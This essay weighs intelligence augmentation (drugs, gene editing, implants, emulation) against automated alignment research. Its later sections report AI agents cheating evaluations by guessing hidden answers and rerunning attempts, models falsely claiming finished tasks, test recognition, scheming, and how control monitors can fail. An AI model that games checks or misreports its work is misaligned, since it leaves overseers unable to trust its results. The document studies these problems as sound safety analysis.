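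Stimulants therefore seem useful for getting a tired person back to normal. They could help a researcher who sleeps badly, though sleeping better would probably help as much.

Stimulating the brain from outside the skull has a similar record. One common method sends a weak electric current through the scalp, and another uses magnetic pulses. In 2015 the neuroscientist Jared Horvath and two colleagues pooled studies of single sessions of electrical stimulation in healthy adults and found no reliable effect on any mental ability they examined. Repeated sessions may do more. In 2022 researchers at Boston University stimulated the brains of people aged 65 to 88 for twenty minutes a day, four days in a row. The participants remembered word lists better for at least a month, and those who started with the weakest abilities gained most.

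Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* describes magnetic stimulation as "counting up from negative up to zero". He thinks it might free someone from an unhelpful state of mind but probably wouldn't raise the limit of what they can understand. The results in older people fit that description. They don't rule out a better technique, since present devices affect large areas of the brain at once. But nobody knows which finer pattern of stimulation would make a healthy person smarter.

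### Editing the genes of an adult brain

A more ambitious idea is to give adults the genetic variants that embryo selection would give to children. Denecke, who writes as GeneSmith, and Korpan set out a plan for this in *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible* (2023). Their aim from the start was to "make alignment researchers smarter, then kindly ask those researchers to solve alignment."

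A doctor would inject the patient with lipid nanoparticles, the tiny bubbles of fat that carry the active ingredient of some COVID-19 vaccines. The particles would contain instructions for making a gene editor, along with guide molecules that match the places to be changed. They would travel through the blood to the brain and enter its cells, which would build the editor. The editor would then find the matching places and change the DNA there. The plan relied on base editors and prime editors, a newer and more versatile kind.

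Denecke and Korpan estimated that between 10,000 and 24,000 variants affect intelligence, by about 0.2 IQ points each. They then reduced the expected benefit for adults step by step. They guessed that only half of the intended edits would succeed in an average cell, and that a variant would have only half as much effect in an adult as in an embryo. Editors could reach about 90% of the variants, and 98% of those were in parts of the genome where a mistake would be fairly safe. Unintended changes might cost another 5% of the benefit. Multiplied together, these figures leave about 21% of what perfect editing of an embryo would achieve:

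0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 0.21

With the genetic data available in 2023, perfect editing of an embryo would have added about 30 IQ points, so an adult would have gained about six. Far more data would increase these gains by showing which variants matter. With test scores and DNA from three million people, and 2,500 edits per cell, Denecke and Korpan thought an adult might gain more than 100 points. That agrees with their other figures, since 2,500 edits worth 0.2 points each total 500 points, and 21% of that is about 105.

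The first difficulty is making so many edits. The most edits they could find at different places in one human cell was 31 with one kind of editor and three with another, in a type of laboratory cell that is unusually easy to edit. They suggested making about 100 at a time. At that rate, 2,500 edits would take 25 rounds of treatment, and the patient's immune system might learn to attack the particles or the editor long before the last round.

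Getting the editors into the brain may be harder still. The brain has roughly 200 billion cells, and a treatment that reached only a few of them would do almost nothing. Most nanoparticles end up in the liver, and the blood-brain barrier keeps out most of the rest. Denecke and Korpan pointed to an experiment in which researchers got particles across by attaching a molecule that the barrier normally lets through. The manager of a laboratory that engineers immune cells, commenting on GeneSmith's post, thought choosing and making the edits were relatively easy, but delivering editors inside a living body at any scale was "HARD". Medicine has since made some progress. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with an editor designed for his particular mutation, but they were correcting a single gene in the liver, where most of the particles go anyway.

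Even if engineers solved all of that, the edits might do little, because many of the variants may have their effect while the brain is growing. Denecke and Korpan themselves give the example of *DCX*, a gene that is active in young neurons as they move into place. It is about 80 times less active at age 27 than at its peak before birth, so editing it in an adult would probably come too late to change how the brain was built. Editing genes that stay active throughout life, including some that maintain the connections between neurons, seems more promising.

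Nobody knows how the variants divide between these two groups, and the calculation depends on this more than on anything else. One sceptical reader of GeneSmith's proposal thought that brain development leaves perhaps 1% to 20% of adult ability open to change. If 1% to 20% of each variant's effect survives into adulthood, rather than the 50% that Denecke and Korpan assumed, the gain from 2,500 edits falls from 105 points to between 2 and 42.

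Denecke and Korpan responded to this kind of doubt by noting that about 84% of genes are active somewhere in the adult brain, and that gene therapy already cures some adults of sickle cell disease. But a gene can be active in adults and no longer affect intelligence. Sickle cell treatment works because doctors edit stem cells outside the body, and those cells go on making new blood for the rest of the patient's life. An adult brain, by contrast, makes very few new neurons, and its long-distance wiring is already in place.

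Cells would also end up with different sets of edits. Denecke and Korpan were somewhat reassured that an average neuron has about 1,500 random mutations by age 45 and still works. But they acknowledged that random mutations mostly fall in unimportant places, while the edits would target important ones.

Researchers could answer the main question fairly cheaply by editing the same variants in mouse embryos and adult mice, then comparing how well the two groups learned. Denecke and Korpan expected no company to pay for this, because the diseases that companies now treat don't depend on genes active only in childhood. Benson-Tilsen puts the optimistic ceiling for adult editing at two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points, which would be an enormous gain for someone who is already a good researcher. By 2025, however, Denecke and Korpan were concentrating on embryos.

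Other biological methods are at an earlier stage. *Overview of some biotech based adult intelligence*, a 2025 forum post, reports that people with higher IQs tend to have neurons with longer and more branched dendrites, the fibres that receive signals. In one group of patients, these differences accounted for about a quarter of the variation in IQ. A drug that made dendrites grow might therefore raise IQ, but uncontrolled growth could cause seizures or tumours. According to the post, nobody has reliable estimates of how many IQ points such methods could add.

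Benson-Tilsen has considered signalling molecules that might let an adult learn as easily as a child, and transplants of more than 100 million new neurons. He suspects that some opportunities for learning may close permanently when the growing brain removes its unused long-distance connections. He also points out that a shortage of neurons may not be what limits thinking, in which case a transplant would be dangerous surgery with no benefit.

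### What brain implants can do

Brain-computer interfaces have already helped some people communicate. In 2023 a team in San Francisco reported on a woman who had lost her speech after a stroke. Using 253 electrodes on the surface of her brain, a computer turned her attempts to speak into text at 78 words per minute, compared with about 150 in ordinary conversation, but it got about a quarter of the words wrong. The following year, a team at the University of California, Davis reported on a man with motor neurone disease who had 256 electrodes in his brain. His system was slower, at about 32 words per minute, but it got more than 97% of the words right.

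Neuralink put its first implant into a person in January 2024. The device has 1,024 electrodes on fine threads, and it let a paralysed man move a cursor by thought. Many of the threads slipped out of place within weeks, but engineers recovered the lost performance by changing the software. The man eventually controlled the cursor at about eight bits per second, well short of the 100 that Vinge had hoped for in 1993. By January 2026, Neuralink said 21 people were taking part in its trials.

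These devices pick up signals from the parts of the brain that control movement when a person tries to speak or move a hand, and software works out which movement the person intended. They don't read thoughts in general. For someone who is paralysed, this replaces a connection that disease or injury has broken. A healthy person's own connection works better than the implant. Electrodes that help people remember would be closer to augmentation. In 2018 researchers in North Carolina used them to raise scores on memory tests by about a third, but their patients had epilepsy, which often damages memory.

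Sending information into the brain has the same problem. If Anyone Builds It points out that screens already bring the internet into people's heads. The visual system takes in words very efficiently. To beat reading, an implant would have to fit new knowledge into what the person already believes and can do, and scientists are far from knowing how the brain stores any of that. Keyboards and steering wheels are similarly hard to beat for getting information out.

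In 2024 Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology estimated that people think and act at about ten bits per second, whether they are typing, playing a video game or solving a Rubik's cube, while their senses take in something like a billion. If that is roughly right, sending data into the brain faster would help little, because people would still think at the same slow rate.

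Benson-Tilsen thinks connecting parts of a brain to each other would be more useful than connecting the brain to a computer. Programmers don't know how to write code that would help neurons solve philosophical problems, but neurons that can exchange signals may learn to use them. White matter, the wiring that carries signals over long distances, makes up about half of a human brain and only about a tenth of a rodent's. This suggests to him that long-distance communication is important for intelligence and that it evolved despite a large biological burden. Electronic links between distant regions could add more of this communication, at higher speed.

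He guesses that this would take more than a million connections to make a large difference, and present implants have fewer than ten thousand. Electrodes also tend to kill more neurons than they record from, which is tolerable with a thousand electrodes but not with a million. Linking two people's brains might need only about a hundredth as many connections, so somebody may be able to try it fairly soon. But two people who can exchange signals quickly might collaborate very well without either being able to understand anything new.

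### Merging with AI

Some technology executives hope that brain interfaces will join people with AI as well as make them smarter. Elon Musk, who co-founded Neuralink in 2016, has described its long-term aim as a kind of symbiosis with AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in his 2017 essay *The Merge* that merging with machines was probably the best outcome for people, because two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict. In January 2026 Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, announced about $250 million in funding to develop interfaces that don't need electrodes inside brain tissue.

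The entrepreneur Jed McCaleb made the argument more fully in *We have to Upgrade*, a forum post from 2023. He thought AGI was inevitable and that humans as they are would soon lose control of it. He also thought any alignment would be unstable once a system was much smarter than its makers and changing by itself. Even if people kept control, he wrote, the worst of them would have far more power to do harm. He concluded that people have no good future unless they become superintelligent too, and wiser. He imagined humans as something like the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion, attached to a vast new artificial cortex.

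McCaleb guessed that the upgrade would take about 15 years and that people would stay in control for about six, so he wanted to speed up work on interfaces and find ways to keep control for longer. One person replied that the chance of an upgrade in 15 years was essentially zero. Another had trained as a neuroscientist to work on augmentation, but left the field partly because academic institutions discouraged any research aimed at improving on normal ability. This person agreed with McCaleb about the goal, but thought it would be easier to gain time by delaying AI than by speeding up the neuroscience.

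Carl Shulman gave the most detailed objection. He expected that a person linked to an AI could keep up with AI alone for no more than a few weeks or months. The machine part would keep improving while the human part stayed the same, until the pair was effectively just an AI. Augmentation would therefore have to help earlier, by improving people's decisions when they build the first AGI.

He also saw little use for interfaces in alignment itself. He argued that nobody should let an AI they don't trust read and write to their brain, and that a trusted AI that wants to help will understand them perfectly well when they speak. In his view, people are held back by how fast they think, not how fast they communicate.

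Shulman's objection is hard to answer. In McCaleb's picture the machine would do most of the thinking, which brings back the alignment problem, as Bostrom had noted about brain-computer links in general. Shulman did suggest that if an interface could reveal whether someone was sincere, the leaders of the United States and China might use it to prove to each other that they meant to keep a treaty on AGI. Present implants couldn't do this, because they detect attempted movements, and the tongue moves the same way whether or not the speaker is lying.

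### Copying a brain into a computer

Whole brain emulation would remove the limits of biology. Scientists would first have to map a brain's neurons and their connections, then work out how each type of neuron behaves.

Brain mapping has advanced quickly. In 2024 an international team published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. In 2025 another group mapped a cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain, with about 500 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and is more than a million times larger than that piece. Researchers make these maps by cutting dead tissue into thousands of extremely thin slices and photographing each one, so nobody could survive being uploaded with present methods.

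Turning a map into a working brain is also still an unsolved problem. Researchers have used the fly map to build a simple simulation, which correctly predicted some of the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts when it tastes sugar. But the simulation treated neurons as nearly identical units and could not learn. Benson-Tilsen sees the slower changes in neurons as the main scientific gap. Scientists understand fairly well what happens in a neuron within a second, but much less about changes that take longer than about five seconds. He thinks people need those slower changes for any thinking worth copying.

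Supporters think emulation could be the safest way to reach superintelligence, because an accurate copy of a kind and careful researcher would start out kind and careful. Engineers could save the upload's state before each modification and restore it if her character changed. They could also inspect everything that happened in the simulated brain, which nobody can do with a living one. An upload that ran ten times faster than a biological brain could do thirty years of alignment research in three, and a thousand copies could work at once, though they would all have the same blind spots. Shulman thought emulations could go further than any other form of augmentation, since people could improve them gradually.

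Benson-Tilsen considers emulation the most dangerous method on his list, partly because an inaccurate copy might have distorted values. Like Bostrom and Yudkowsky, he also fears that a project that half succeeded would help people build a powerful AI first. Progress would also be hard to measure. Testing a complete emulation would be extremely expensive, and when researchers test a small part, they often don't know what the right result should be.

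Shulman shares the worry about partial success. He suggests using early AGI to attempt emulation, since it could do the science quickly. That might work well, but somebody would have to align that AGI first, so uploaded researchers could not help with the step that Yudkowsky and Soares fear most. The alternative is to develop emulation during a halt. Governments would then have to decide whether research on how the cortex learns counts as AI research, and there is a good case that it does.

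The table compares the methods for healthy adults. The possible gains are rough judgements, except where the text gives a calculation.

| Method | Demonstrated gain | Possible gain | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| University education | About 0.4 IQ points per year | A few points | Likely candidates have already had it |
| Memory training | Large on the practised task, almost none in wider ability | Almost none | Skills do not carry over |
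| Stimulant drugs | Equivalent to 0 to 3 points, for a few hours | Little more | More effort, but not better thinking |
| Brain stimulation | No reliable general gain | Unknown, probably small | Nobody knows what pattern would help |
| Adult gene editing | None | 2 to 105 points in the calculations above | Delivery to the brain, and variants that act only during development |
| Brain-computer interfaces | None, though they restore communication to paralysed people | Unknown | Too few connections, and no proven way to use more |
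| Whole brain emulation | None | Very large | Poor understanding of slow changes in neurons, and the danger of half-success |

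## Could AI do the work that smarter people are wanted for?

No drug or implant now available would give an adult researcher the insight Yudkowsky and Soares are looking for. AI companies have turned to the models they already have. Automated alignment research is the main rival to augmentation because it offers more thinking about alignment without waiting for enhanced children to grow up. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wants it so that safety research can keep pace as AI begins to build itself.

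AI could also make human researchers more capable, which would be augmentation in Engelbart's broad sense. Whether AI does the alignment research or helps people do it, someone has to tell good work from bad.

### How the loop is supposed to work

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe a typical version of the plan. They work at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, and have serious doubts about it. The loop has four steps:

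1. Developers start with a model that they have good reason to think is not scheming, meaning that it does not secretly pursue goals of its own.
2. Many copies of this model, together with human researchers, look for ways to align its successor, which should be only a little more capable.
3. People and AI combine the results into an overall estimate of how likely the successor is to be scheming.
4. If the estimate is low enough, the successor joins the workforce and helps to align the model after it. People hand over more of the research each time.

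This approach is attractive because no human or machine has to align something far more capable than itself. But mistakes can accumulate. If each estimate has a 95% chance of being right, and the mistakes are independent, a chain of ten estimates has only about a 60% chance of being entirely right.

In the early rounds, people choose what the agents should measure, decide whether a good score means a better model or just one that is good at the test, and weigh the evidence as a whole. Later, the agents would invent their own measures and write more of the overall estimate. People would then be like a funding body reading reports from the scientists it pays.

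### Where AI research can be checked

AI agents do best on work that is easy to check. METR (2026) found that agents inside AI companies finished some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. In these projects, such as rewriting an existing program or hunting for security holes, anyone can quickly see whether the result works. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complains that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, regards this as ordinary business. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that outsiders are finding it harder to keep track.

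AI has proved mathematical results that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Language models also write convincing proofs that are wrong, but mathematicians can have a proof written in a formal language and run it through a program such as Lean, which checks that each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The check works no matter who wrote the proof or whether they meant to deceive anyone. A person still has to read the theorem to make sure it states what they wanted to know, but the theorem is usually far shorter than the proof.

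An AI could prove theorems about alignment too, but somebody would first have to define what it means for a system to act on human values precisely enough for a theorem, and nobody knows how. A proof that a program never deletes a certain file is easy to check, but we would learn little from it about what the program would do if it controlled an army.

Bowkis and colleagues call tasks with clear standards of success "crisp" and the rest "fuzzy". Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when people judge them badly without realising it, and alignment has many of these. Researchers would most like to know whether a powerful model would do something terrible if it had the chance, but they can't safely give it the chance. They have to use indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, readings of the model's internal activity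 and experiments on weaker models, and then decide how much they can conclude from it.

### Two studies done largely by AI

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave Claude a problem that resembles the one people will face with superintelligence. A weak model has to teach a stronger one, even though the weak model's answers are often wrong. In the main task, the models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. A teaching method scored 0 if the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 if it did as well as it would have after learning from correct answers.

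Two of the researchers spent a week adjusting four known methods, and the best scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, sharing their findings on a forum, reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. The copies' best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems. But when the researchers tried another of the leading methods on a much larger commercial model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers suspect they applied it badly.

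The agents also cheated. They noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so they could do well without learning from the weak teacher. They worked out some hidden answers by changing one guess at a time and watching the score. The researchers had not foreseen these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set AI agents the broader task of reducing ten known faults, including deception, agreeing with users who are wrong, and giving in to prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to invent training methods for a small model, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. A separate program scored the results, and the researchers kept one test for each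 fault hidden from the agents. For all ten faults, the top method improved the score on the hidden test, and the methods chosen for further testing still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising methods, together covering seven of the faults. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the test favored the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the humans.

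It is less clear whether the agents benefit from human guidance. Chen's agents did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea. Wen's agents did much better when each started with a different broad direction, because otherwise they converged on a few popular approaches.

Chen and colleagues also tried something close to one round of the loop. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tested more than 50 solutions, and the best scored 65% on an automated audit. The released Opus 4.8, after all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet's result is impressive for a method that used only about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet had been trying to score well on that particular audit, and the early version had already had some alignment training.

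A monitor flagged 39 of the study's 1,601 methods for cheating. Most were attempts to get a higher score by chance by rerunning the same method, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The monitor was another copy of Claude, and Chen and colleagues point out that the agents were not trying hard to hide what they were doing.

In both studies, AI did well after people had decided what counts as success. The studies give less reason to expect AI to do well on faults that nobody has noticed, or that appear only in more capable models, because there is no score to improve. Some faults may also appear only after an agent has worked for days, and researchers can't test hundreds of ideas if each test takes a week.

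### Mistakes that reviewers would miss

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the loop could fail even if no model tried to sabotage it. If developers train AI on human approval, it will learn to avoid only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Some of its mistakes may also be too strange for a reviewer to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model taking the test would know from the filename that it was being tested.

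AI models already misreport their work. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. People can catch most of this now, but it will be harder to catch in research that takes an expert a month to follow.

Good studies can also lead to a bad conclusion if they share a false assumption. Suppose reviewers think a new model is equally likely to be safe or scheming, and then read ten favourable studies, each with a result three times as likely from a safe model as from a scheming one. If the studies are independent, the odds that the model is safe rise to about 59,000 to one. But suppose all ten rest on the same assumption about how models work, which has a 10% chance of being false, and a scheming model would produce these results as easily as a safe one if it is. The chance that the model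 is scheming is then about one in eleven. Reviewers could not detect the problem from any single study, and an eleventh study with the same assumption would barely reduce that chance.

Human researchers share assumptions too, as the alchemists did, but copies of one AI model probably have even more in common.

### What METR's review found

AI companies already produce something like the overall estimate in the loop. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting on goals of their own. The argument relies partly on experience with earlier models and partly on tests of the new ones. Anthropic lists weaknesses in it, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks and that their behaviour may change suddenly as they get larger. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, so AI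 has begun to help people judge whether AI is safe.

In October, METR published its own review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers guessed that Anthropic was right that the risk in July had been low. They thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell. They described their review as fairly lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

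Limited ability is a poor long-term reason for confidence, because the loop needs each model to be more capable than the last. Two weeks later, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought the July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

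More access does not necessarily settle such questions. Much of the confidential evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could plausibly be read in several ways, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. On alignment, METR (2026) had warned in March that good test results mean less if models can recognise a test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI might try to undermine human control, and that training may simply have taught models to do well on the companies' benchmarks.

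METR's reviewers, whose intelligence had not been augmented, noticed how weak the evidence was. That is somewhat encouraging about present researchers, although the reviewers were looking for gaps in someone else's argument rather than their own. Their main difficulty seems to have been a lack of good ways to measure alignment. Smarter people might invent better measures, but a larger field with more money might too.

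### Would such an AI already be dangerous?

In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares treat the hope that AI will "do our alignment homework" as a sign of desperation. They argue that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would have to be smart enough to be dangerous. They also argue that developers can't train a narrow specialist in alignment, because they have no correct answers to train it on, and that if an AI did propose a solution, nobody could check whether it was safe.

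Supporters of automation reply that the AI doesn't need to be smarter than the best people. Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of copies of an AI that is merely a good researcher could, in principle, do months of human work in hours. This would help if alignment needs a lot of competent work, but much less if alignment is like Yudkowsky's detective novel, which a crowd can't read any faster than one person.

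They also argue that developers can get useful work from a model they don't trust. Researchers in a field called AI control design ways to do this, such as having other models monitor everything the model does and limiting which computers it can reach. These precautions make escape less likely. They are less effective against a model that doesn't try to escape but produces subtly flawed research, because somebody still has to find the flaw.

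A third reply is that judging an idea is easier than having it. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent coming up with them. However, they were checking methods that had a numerical score, and they expect that if developers reward only results, agents will produce ideas that are hard to verify.

For fuzzier questions, some researchers hope to use debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides and a person judges only the point they disagree on. Geoffrey Irving helped invent this method in 2018. He and his co-authors, including Bowkis, now doubt that existing versions can handle many pieces of overlapping evidence.

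In an interview recorded in June 2026, Irving told Tom Reed that the companies' plans could work but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. All the evidence comes from models that are still below human level in important ways, and he expects a sharp change when models surpass the people supervising them. At DeepMind he had worked on a model that avoided racist remarks when it answered factual questions but readily wrote racist poems after the team taught it to write poetry.

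Resolution, the nonprofit that Irving co-founded, plans to use AI heavily for mathematical work on alignment, since AI can suggest conjectures, look for counterexamples and verify proofs. A proof that some training method must fail would be valuable even without a method that works, because developers would know to abandon it. Using AI this way may be the best answer to Yudkowsky and Soares, since it turns part of alignment into mathematics, where people can check the work. But a theorem about a simplified model may not hold for a real one.

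Augmented researchers' work would also be hard to check, since few outsiders could follow their reasoning. The advantage Yudkowsky and Soares see in them therefore depends as much on their motives as on their intelligence.

Work from 2026 shows that some AI is useful for alignment research while still limited enough that METR considers the risk low. Nobody knows whether this will also be true of an AI that can handle the fuzzy parts of that research.

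### Do people and AI do better together?

Even if AI can't do the research alone, it might make human researchers better at it. People often do better with AI than without it, but that can be because the AI is good at the task. Working together adds something only if the pair does better than either the person or the AI would alone.

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology combined 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two working together. On average, the pairs did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better. In an experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. Pairs tended to do better than the stronger partner when that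 was the person and worse when it was the AI, probably because people have to know when to overrule the AI.

Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023, but a trial with a language model found a similar problem. Fifty American doctors worked through difficult cases, half of them with help from GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

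Chess suggests that a good partnership between humans and AI may not last. In 2005, two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters, much as Vinge had hoped. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing.

Alignment researchers may still have something to add, because they are better placed than a model to decide what people care about. But nobody has shown how researchers and models should divide the work. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts research problems that were solved too recently for the AI to have learned the answers. Experimenters could then try different kinds of team and see which reach the right result.

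Asking researchers whether AI was helping them would not be enough to find out. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they were allowed to use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved so much since then that the measured slowdown is probably out of date, but people who feel cleverer when using AI could still be misjudging its effect.

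### Losing the ability to check

People who rely on AI may also get worse at working without it. In 2025 researchers in Poland reported on 19 experienced doctors who had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. Before they had the AI, the doctors found at least one growth that can turn into cancer in 28% of patients. After they had started using it, they found one in 22% of patients when they worked without it. The study did not assign doctors at random, so something else, such as a change in the mix of patients, may explain the drop.

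Trials with learners are more convincing. Nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Those who had an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems, but scored 17% lower in a later exam without AI than those who had practised without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. In a smaller trial by Anthropic, 52 programmers learned to use an unfamiliar set of software tools. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without.

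A plan that relies on people to catch an AI's mistakes requires reviewers who can recognize a suspicious result. Researchers learn to do this by running experiments that go wrong. If agents run all the experiments, the next generation of reviewers may never learn it, even though the plan requires their judgment to improve with each round. Biological augmentation doesn't have this drawback, because an augmented person would still be clever without a computer.

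Research groups could reduce the loss by having people do some projects unaided, as airline pilots practise flying by hand. They could also make the agents' work easier to follow. Chen and colleagues required each agent to explain its method in a short paper before it saw any results, so it could not invent a justification afterwards. Both practices take time, and a company racing its competitors will be tempted to drop them.

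### Making AI good at philosophy

Wei Dai, who argued for augmentation in 2011, also wants AI to become competent at philosophy. He thinks parts of alignment are philosophical, so if AI can't do philosophy, automated research will have to wait for human philosophers. He also worries that if alignment succeeds, people will suddenly have enormous power and might use it to make a catastrophic mistake. An AI that reasoned well about values could warn them first.

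Suppose a company wants an AI to do what people would want if they knew more and thought for longer. Somebody has to decide how that thinking should go, because the same person might reach different values after ten years in a monastery than after ten years in politics. No experiment can show which result is right. An AI that was brilliant at engineering but poor at philosophy might pick one result without noticing there was a choice.

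Training an AI to be better at philosophy is difficult because there are no agreed answers to grade it against. If developers reward arguments that people find convincing, they may get a very persuasive AI with no better judgement. Wei Dai has therefore been interested in metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how people make progress in it. A good theory of metaphilosophy might show developers what to train for, but nobody has one. More intelligent philosophers might find one, or at least be better judges of an AI's arguments, so augmentation could help too. A halt would give both efforts more time.

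Some philosophical work is easier to check than to produce. For a long time many philosophers took knowledge to be justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper with two counterexamples. A similar case is someone who reads the correct time from a clock that, unknown to them, stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Their belief is true and they have a good reason for it, but it hardly seems to be knowledge. Most philosophers who read the paper soon agreed that the definition was wrong.

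Developers could test for this talent by training a model only on texts written before such a discovery and seeing whether it finds the same flaw. Passing would be good evidence that the model can refute a bad theory. But philosophers still have not agreed on a definition of knowledge to replace the one Gettier refuted, and alignment researchers would need an AI that could also recognise a good account of human values.

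## Is there time for augmentation to matter?

Genetic methods could produce larger gains than anything adults can now do for themselves, but the children have to grow up before those gains are useful. Even on optimistic assumptions, the first strongly augmented researchers would start work in about 2053. Many forecasters expect AGI before then.

### A timeline for the genetic route

The least certain step is developing a technique strong enough to matter. An optimistic estimate would be five to ten years, assuming a well-funded programme with no serious setbacks, and a sceptical one would be fifty years. Other guesses fall in between, including the thirty years that Visscher and colleagues suggested for large-scale editing.

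Conception and pregnancy take about a year. Benson-Tilsen, writing as TsviBT (2026) in *New cause area*, allows another 15 to 20 years before the child is a working researcher, since John von Neumann began making significant contributions to mathematics at around 20. A critic in the same discussion allows 20 to 25. The critic's range seems safer for planning, because few people start as early as von Neumann did.

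The new researchers would still have to solve the problem. In *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022), Benson-Tilsen models their work as ten stages of inquiry, each of which depends on the one before and takes two years on average. The total is 20 years, give or take about six.

The table adds these steps together from the start of 2027, allowing 20 years for growing up.

| Time to develop the technique | First birth | First researchers | Alignment solved |
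|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2033 | 2053 | 2073 |
| 10 years | 2038 | 2058 | 2078 |
| 50 years | 2078 | 2098 | 2118 |

If the children needed only 15 years, the earliest date for a first researcher would be 2048.

The bans on editing embryos for birth could make the real dates later, although KQED reported that a handful of companies in the San Francisco Bay Area are trying to engineer embryos anyway. Caution could add a longer delay than the law. If a government waited for the first few hundred children to reach the age of ten in good health before allowing thousands more, most of the augmented researchers would start work a decade after the first ones.

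In his 2026 *FAQ* on whether AGI is coming too soon for genetic methods to help, Benson-Tilsen doubts that such a trial is necessary, because billions of living people already show what the relevant variants do. One reader objected that the side effects of combining many variants could take decades to appear, which is most worrying for gains beyond the existing human range.

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but Benson-Tilsen thinks it would probably be no faster. Testing a new treatment on a volunteer may take a year to produce a single result, which practice at the tests could distort. Animal experiments can show whether a treatment is safe, but not whether it would help a person solve abstract problems. For brain implants, each tenfold increase in the number of electrodes could take several years, and strong augmentation might need several such increases. Ten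 consecutive two-year experiments would take as long as raising a child.

He says he would probably leave genetics for a Manhattan Project-scale effort to augment adults. His comparison understates one advantage of adult methods, which is that a lucky discovery could make them work within a few years. A child born today would still be too young to do research in 2035.

### What the AGI forecasts measure

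The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that set a demanding standard for AGI. A system on sale to the public would have to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as they do. The panel also had to estimate when most of its members would agree that such a system existed.

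The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, gave a median of 2047. Once the 20% chance of no AGI this century is included, the experts' probabilities fall to roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

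The panel may be too cautious about the near future. It also predicted the length of the software tasks AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR had published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

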